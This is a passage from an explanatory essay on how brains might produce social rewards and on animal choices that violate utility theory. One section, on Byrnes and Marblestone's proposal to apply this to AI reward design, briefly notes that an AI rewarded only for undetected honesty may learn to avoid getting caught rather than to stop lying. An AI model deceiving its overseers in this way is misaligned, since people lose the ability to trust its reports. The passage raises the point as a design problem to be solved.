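The mouse experiments are better evidence that the hypothalamus can produce a social reward. They support the early steps of Byrnes's account more than the later ones, because gentle touch can signal company without conveying what the companion feels. Byrnes cites other experiments that come closer to showing compassion, in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they were friendly towards. He accepts that this behavior doesn't require his circuit, since rats might find the sound of a contented rat rewarding.

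People born blind can't see faces or eye contact, but they form friendships and care what others think of them. This would count against an account in which social motives depended on an inherited face detector. Byrnes's account also includes detectors for voices, touch and smell, and a voice calling someone's name can play the same part as eye contact, so blind people's social lives are compatible with the account but don't support it much. It would be more useful to measure carefully how strongly people born blind want admiration relative to their compassion. If eye contact is the main thing that turns compassion into a wish for admiration, that relative strength should be lower in people born blind, unless voices fully make up the difference.

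No one has identified the human circuit for any of the crucial steps. Byrnes guesses that the flag is in the preoptic area and that the readout happens somewhere in the front or middle of the cortex. He doesn't know where the brain represents friends and enemies. He believes in the readout partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. That is a reason to investigate the readout, but not strong evidence that it exists.

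### An experiment that could refute the account

Researchers could test the third step in people. When someone makes eye contact with Anna, her cortex should briefly respond less to signals from her own body, such as her heartbeat. If sufficiently precise recordings showed no drop, even when she correctly recognised the other person's feelings, Byrnes would be wrong about the change in attention. He would then have no explanation of how the brain tells Zoe's stress from Anna's, and his derivations of compassion and admiration would fail.

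A drop would be weaker evidence in his favour, because any interesting sight might distract Anna from her body. A better experiment would compare faces with equally striking objects.

Researchers could also look for the flag. Byrnes suggests first finding the cells that detect faces, or another sign of a fellow animal, and then studying each group of cells they connect to. Some of those groups should also respond to the other signs, and should respond when the animal expects a companion that is not yet present. If a thorough search of the hypothalamus and brainstem found no such cells, the flag he describes would not exist. He hopes the search will become easier with a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years.

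### Why Byrnes and Marblestone want to apply this to AI

Byrnes studies human social motives mainly to learn how to make AI systems care about people. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that researchers have put a lot of work into how AI systems learn from rewards and very little into what the rewards should be. The choice of rewards can completely change what a system learns to do. A program that learns to win a board game from rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss will learn to lose if a programmer swaps the two numbers.

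A reward for honesty is hard to write because a programmer can penalise only the lies that someone detects, so an AI system may learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes thinks human social rewards partly escape this problem because they depend on thoughts as well as behaviour. A person can feel bad about hurting a friend even if nobody finds out. An AI system with a similar reward would need a way to read its own internal concepts, as the learned predictors do in his account of the brain.

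Marblestone suggests comparing related species that have different social instincts, to see which inherited circuits differ. Neither he nor Byrnes proposes copying all human motives, which include spite. Marblestone also warns that a method that works in human brains might not work for an AI system far more capable than people.

Their proposal depends on future AI learning in a brain-like way, with a reward function that keeps training the system as it acts in the world. Byrnes expects AI developers to move towards such systems. Marblestone accepts that if large language models are enough, Byrnes's model of the brain will have little to offer AI safety. One reader of Byrnes's article thought this condition too strict, because developers already use reinforcement learning to shape how language models behave and so also have to decide what to reward.

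## Animal choices that break the rules of utility theory

Sweetness, digging and company can each be rewarding for inherited reasons, but an animal often has to give up one to get another. If it has a utility function, all of its choices must fit a single ranking. Choices that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, don't fit any ranking.

The worm *C. elegans* seems to choose between smells in this way. According to *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but preferred diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. As with the imaginary rat, no set of numbers can represent these choices, because trimethylthiazole would need a number higher than its own.

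A group's choices can form a cycle even if no member's choices do. Suppose one worm ranks the smells T, I, D, another ranks them I, D, T, and a third ranks them D, T, I. Each worm is consistent, but two of the three prefer T to I, two prefer I to D, and two prefer D to T. The experimenters ruled out this explanation for the worms' cycle and traced it to single sensory neurons within the worm, where the smells affect each other's signals unequally.

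### Grey jays and raisins

In 1997 the biologist Thomas Waite offered raisins to 12 wild grey jays storing food for the winter in Ontario. The raisins lay inside two wire-mesh tubes, and a jay could enter only one tube per visit. Going further into a tube was presumably more frightening. Option A was one raisin 28 centimetres into the tube, B was two raisins at 42 centimetres, and C was three at 56. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options.

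On average, the jays chose A over B 71% of the time and B over C 82% of the time, and all 12 birds had both preferences. But they chose A over C only 48% of the time. If each option had a fixed value and the jays chose in proportion to value, they would have chosen A over C about 92% of the time, because odds of about 2.4 to 1 for A over B and 4.6 to 1 for B over C multiply to 11 to 1.

This is good evidence against fixed values but weaker evidence of cycles. Five jays chose C more often than A, which completes a cycle. For three of them, the margin was unlikely to be due to chance, but none of these results remained statistically significant after Waite corrected for testing 12 birds. Most of the jays had no clear preference between A and C, which still doesn't fit a ranking, because A should be well ahead of C.

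A simple rule could produce this pattern. Suppose a jay takes the nearer raisins unless the other tube has enough extra raisins to tempt it further in. One extra isn't enough, but two sometimes are. Under this rule, the jay would compare the differences between the tubes without working out what either option is worth.

Researchers need many choices to identify a cycle, because a few can form one by accident. An animal that chose at random, once between each pair of three options, would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible combinations are cycles. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, a full macaque's choices among foods such as apple, sweet potato and white bread formed several cycles, but it chose only twice between each pair. The monkeys were more consistent when hungry. A full monkey may hardly care which food it gets,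 so its choices would be closer to random. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* notes that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce in human and animal data.

### A third kind of flower

Animals can break another rule of utility theory without choosing in a cycle. If each option has a fixed value, adding a poor third option should not change the relative preference between the first two. In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) tested this with 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in the Rocky Mountains. The artificial flowers were wells of sugar water in a plastic plate, with coloured rings to show what each well contained. Every bird chose between two kinds of flower in one treatment and among three in the other. The table shows the average share of each bird's last 100 visits that went to each kind of flower.

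| Flower | Volume (microlitres) | Sugar | Visits with two kinds | Visits with three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 45 | 30% | 59% | 54% |
| Strong | 15 | 40% | 41% | 28% |
| Decoy | 10 | 35% | — | 17% |

If each flower had a fixed value to the birds, the decoy would have taken visits from the other flowers in proportion to their original shares, leaving 49% for the large flower and 34% for the strong one. Instead, it took most of its visits from the strong flower. Seven birds visited one of the original flowers more often after the decoy appeared. One of them went to the large flower 45 times out of 100 with two kinds of flower and 54 times with three, even though it also visited the decoy 25 times.

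Bateson and colleagues had expected the opposite. Human shoppers tend to switch towards an option that is better than the decoy in every way, which here was the strong flower. They suggest the birds mostly paid attention to volume, which varied far more than sweetness did. The decoy was closest in volume to the strong flower, so it would have competed mainly with the strong flower. This explains the average shift but not why some birds visited the large flower more often than before.

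The birds' average ranking of the flowers was the same in both treatments and matched the energy each flower provided, so a utility function could represent it. But the strength of the preference changed, which matters if utility is supposed to measure how much better one option is than another.

### Food that an animal first met when hungry

Pompilio and Kacelnik's *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* describes starlings that learned to get the same food from two sources, using one when they were hungrier and the other when they were less hungry. The birds later preferred the source they had used when hungrier, regardless of how hungry they were during the test. Starlings can even prefer a source that takes longer to deliver the food.

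Locusts do something similar. *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) reports an experiment in which locusts ate peppermint-flavoured grass when they were hungrier and lemon-flavoured grass when they were less hungry. They later preferred the peppermint grass. When the researchers swapped the flavours, the preference reversed.

Both animals may store how rewarding the food was when they ate it. Under the drive formula used earlier for salt and hunger, the same food is worth 20 to a very hungry animal and 4 to a slightly hungry one. An animal that stored and later compared those values would choose the source where it had eaten when very hungry, although the food is the same. Balleine's rats made a similar mistake when they were full but kept pressing a lever they had learned to press when hungry.

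### How a cycle can maximise fitness

A change of state can explain why an animal's preferences reverse, as when a rat prefers sugar when hungry and sleep when full. It can also explain why preferences form a cycle. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, give the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later.

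The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed that an animal can appear to choose in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A, even when every choice maximises its fitness. This can happen because each option affects the animal's state when it makes later choices.

A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose an animal must eat at least once by tomorrow evening or it will starve, and it leaves one offspring on each evening that it is alive. There are three places it might spend the day:

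- The burrow has no food and no danger.
- The bush always has food, but a predator kills 5% of visitors.
- The field has food half the time, and a predator kills 10% of visitors.

Only two of these places are available, the same two on both days. The table gives the expected number of offspring for each choice today, assuming the animal makes the best choice tomorrow.

| Places available | Expected offspring | Best choice today |
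|---|---|---|
| Burrow and bush | 1.95 for the burrow, 1.90 for the bush | Burrow |
| Bush and field | 1.85 for the bush, 1.76 for the field | Bush |
| Field and burrow | 1.55 for the field, 1.45 for the burrow | Field |

If the animal stays in the burrow today and visits the bush tomorrow, it can expect 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 offspring. If it visits the bush first, it can expect 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90. The bush never runs out of food, so the animal does better to put off the danger. But if the only food is in the field, the animal should go today, because it may need a second try.

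The animal chooses the burrow over the bush, the bush over the field, and the field over the burrow. This cycle disappears if each outcome includes the options available tomorrow. "Burrow today, with the bush available tomorrow" is worth 1.95, while "burrow today, with only the field available tomorrow" is worth 1.45. These are different outcomes, so they can have different places in one consistent ranking.

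Some choices that appear to violate utility theory can therefore still fit a utility function defined over both options and states. The grey jays' choices might be an example, since each pair of options stayed the same for 50 visits. But Waite didn't claim that these choices maximised fitness, and nobody measured how the jays' expectations changed between tests.

### Testing the defence with starlings

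Schuck-Paim and colleagues showed how to check whether an animal's state explains its choices. People can read about a third option, or decoy, but an animal has to learn about it by trying it, so the decoy can change how much the animal eats before the test.

In one experiment, starlings chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter delay. A third option, the decoy, came in two versions, one of which provided food faster overall. Birds trained with the slower decoy would therefore eat less during a session.

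The experimenters first left out the decoys and used extra food to imitate the difference in food intake. Starlings that had eaten less preferred the larger, later meal more strongly. They then trained two groups of six birds with the decoys. In one group, they let intake vary, and the birds again tended to prefer the larger meal more when they had eaten less. In the other, they gave the birds extra food to make up the difference, and found no effect of which decoy the birds had trained with.

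This suggests that hunger, rather than a comparison with the decoy, changed the starlings' preference. But the groups were small, and the effect in the group with varying intake fell just short of statistical significance. Failing to detect an effect in six birds also doesn't rule one out.

The hummingbirds' choices are harder to explain this way. The energy each flower provided and the birds' shares of visits imply that adding the decoy reduced their intake rate by only about 5%. The birds could also return to the flowers throughout the day. But Bateson and colleagues did not equalise intake, so a small effect of hunger remains possible.

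### What should count as a state

Redescribing an animal's state after seeing its choices would make this defence empty, just as redescribing the outcomes would. An observer could always say that A is worth less on Tuesdays, or less after the animal has seen B. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, warn that if value can depend on any recent event, it adds nothing to what the events and choices already explain.

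Researchers therefore have to specify beforehand which states affect utility. They can include hunger, for example, if they can measure or control it independently of the animal's choices and predict which way it will shift those choices. The starling experiment met this standard, because the hunger explanation would have failed if the decoys had changed the birds' preferences just as much after the researchers equalised food intake.

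The state must also affect what the options will do for the animal from now on. Present hunger meets this condition, and so do the places available tomorrow in the burrow example. Hunger at the time of learning does not, because two identical foods will nourish a starling equally well however hungry it was when it learned about each one. The choices of the starlings and locusts are therefore still evidence against a utility function over outcomes and states, unless past hunger provides useful information about the food. Their choices are consistent with an inherited reward that depends on hunger, if the animals learn by storing the reward without the state that produced it.

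A model can also fix in advance how state affects value. van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, define the utility of food as

utility = motivation × amount of food

where motivation is the difference between the level of food that the body needs and its present level. In their model, the animal learns an estimate of the amount and multiplies it by its present motivation when it chooses. But it also learns faster when it is more motivated.

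Suppose two sources each give 1 unit of food, and the animal's estimates of them start at zero. After each meal, the learning rule corrects a fraction of the error proportional to the square of motivation. If each meal corrects 40% of the error when motivation is 2, it corrects 10% when motivation is 1. After five meals from one source at motivation 2 and five from the other at motivation 1, the estimates are 0.92 and 0.41, so the animal prefers the source it used when hungrier. After 50 meals from each, both estimates are very close to 1, and the preference should be almost gone. If the animal instead stores how rewarding each meal felt, the preference should last. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training starlings for longer.

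### Neurons that seem to encode value

An animal's choices alone can't show whether its brain contains a common scale of value. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, made while monkeys chose between juices offered in different amounts. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, the two offers are worth the same to it, and a neuron that encodes value should respond equally to both.

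Researchers have found three groups of neurons in this region, and *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* includes them in a model of how the brain chooses. One group encodes the value of an offer, another the value of the offer the monkey chooses, and the third which juice it chooses. The encoded values are those of the juices, not of the movements needed to get them. The neurons also encode an offer the same way whatever the alternative is, which is necessary for the monkey's choices to be transitive.

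Recordings can't establish that these neurons affect choice, but electrical stimulation can provide better evidence. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* concludes that the neurons do affect choice. In its account of the theory, *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* says such neurons are sufficient to generate value-based decisions. This is the strongest support for what Robson and Samuelson called "substantive" utility, because the signal is measurable and connected to choice.

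In rats, however, the same region may have a different role. Researchers recorded from it and disrupted its activity while rats performed a task that separated learning from choosing. The values it represented seemed to help another part of the brain learn which choices to make next time, rather than drive the rats' choices directly.

### Choosing without calculating value

Hayden and Niv argue that animals and people usually choose without calculating economic value, meaning an amount on a single scale that covers every kind of good. They accept that the brain can compute such values when it needs to. But a very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without working out what either is worth, and many everyday choices are between things that meet such different needs.

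A neuron whose activity rises with value might be encoding something else. When a monkey is offered a better juice, it pays more attention, prepares its movement sooner and moves more vigorously. Any of these could produce a signal that looks like value.

Alternatively, the animal could learn directly what to do. Suppose a rat has a red lever that gives three drops of sugar water and a blue lever that gives one. If it presses red and gets more than usual, it becomes more likely to press red again. If it presses blue and gets less than usual, it becomes less likely to press blue. Eventually it presses red almost every time, without storing how much either lever gives. Computer scientists call one family of such methods policy gradients.

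A new pairing could show whether the rat has learned values or only tendencies. Suppose that in another cage it learns to press a green lever for 12 drops and ignore a yellow lever that gives 4. The experimenter then offers it red and yellow together. If the rat has learned values, it will choose yellow, which gives 4 drops to red's 3. If it has learned only tendencies, it will probably choose red, because it has a habit of pressing red and ignoring yellow.

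Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that even this kind of learning needs a common scale. If one lever gives food and another gives warmth, both rewards have to adjust the same tendencies, so the brain must weigh them against each other. The animal then uses a common scale when it learns, even if it doesn't when it chooses. This is a good reply, and it suggests that inherited values might matter most during learning. Genes could set how strongly food and warmth each reinforce behavior without giving the animal a ranking to consult.

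Sripada also argues, less convincingly, that a learned tendency conveys information about value, because the best set of tendencies earns the most reward. Fleeing a dark disc overhead also tends to be a mouse's best response, but we wouldn't infer from this that the mouse had compared fleeing with its other options on a common scale.

### Recent recordings

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support both sides. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, gave monkeys options with several attributes, each shown as a separate picture, and tracked the monkeys' eyes to find out which attribute they were attending to. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encoded the value of that attribute independently of the others in the same option. We would expect this if the monkeys compared options one attribute at a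 time, as the jays may have done with distance and raisins. The finding directly challenges the idea that these neurons combine an option's attributes into a single value.

Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, found evidence of a combined scale in the amygdala. They ranked three gambles by each of two macaques' preferences, then mixed the best and worst until the monkey liked the mixture as much as the middle gamble. If a monkey values half a millilitre of juice as much as a 60% chance of a full millilitre, for example, a neuron that encodes utility should respond equally to both. Amygdala neurons did respond about equally to options that the monkey liked equally, even in a task that involved no choice.

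These findings may be compatible, because they come from different brain regions and different tasks. The brain could compare some attributes separately and combine others. But the amygdala experiment tested trade-offs only between the probability and amount of a reward, so like Schultz's earlier work on dopamine, it doesn't show that a monkey has one scale for food, safety and offspring. Sripada cites brain imaging studies in people that covered more kinds of reward. Activity in the same regions increased with the value of food, money, attractive faces and social rewards, and predicted how people traded some of them off. However, such images average over many neurons, and Hayden and Niv's objection about attention applies to them.

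Sripada distinguishes a common scale in the brain from the utility function of economic theory. A brain could give every option a number and still choose inconsistently if the numbers changed with the alternatives. For example, a jay's brain might score A at 5 and B at 4 in a choice between A and B, B at 5 and C at 4 in a choice between B and C, and C at 5 and A at 4 in a choice between C and A. The brain would use a common scale in each choice but have no utility function over the three options. Sripada therefore sees context effects as compatible with his view. He also accepts that the view would be false for any kind of choice that depended on fixed rules or simple rankings.

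Evidence that some neurons encode value does not by itself show that evolution gave animals a utility function. The neurons would also have to produce the same ranking of options across different menus and different kinds of reward, and no recording has tested more than a small part of that.

### Utility on a scale from 0 to 1,000

Popular accounts can make the evidence sound much more definite. A 2011 online introduction to the neuroscience of motivation described human utilities as "real numbers ranging from 0 to 1,000", measured in action potentials per second. An action potential is the electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires.

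One reader asked where the range came from and objected that the brain often encodes quantities in the combined activity of many neurons rather than in each neuron's firing rate. Another pointed out that things with negative utility could have positive values on this scale. A neuron can fire less than usual when something bad happens, but it can't fire fewer than zero times per second.

Equating a neuron's firing rate with utility confuses a possible signal of utility with utility itself. Doubling every number in a utility function leaves the choices it predicts unchanged, but doubling a neuron's firing rate changes its effect on other cells. According to the introduction, the brain encodes rewards relative to expectations and to the other options available. If so, the same piece of fruit can produce different firing rates on different days, and no single rate is its utility.

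### Behaving as if one had a goal

Economists who use utility only to represent choices can avoid asking what happens in the brain. Hayden and Niv recall Milton Friedman's comparison with an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had calculated the angles but doesn't need to know geometry.

Birch notes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that many biologists treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, although the idea that selection maximises fitness has a bad reputation in population genetics. Melissa Bateson (2010) points out that people who call an animal rational may be referring to how it makes a choice or to which option it chooses. A hummingbird that picks the flower with the most energy has chosen well, whether it calculated the energy or followed a rule about volume.

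The philosopher Samir Okasha draws a related distinction between an organism that behaves as if it had a goal and one that represents the goal. Two animals in the burrow example could make the same choices, one by following three inherited rules and the other by estimating the danger and the chance of finding food. If the danger in the field doubled to 20%, staying in the burrow today would lead to 1.40 expected offspring and going to the field to 1.36. An animal that noticed more hawks and raised its estimate of the danger would stay, while one that followed the old rule would still go out. Even the animal that revised its estimate would not have to represent offspring, since it could choose correctly by weighing only hunger and danger.
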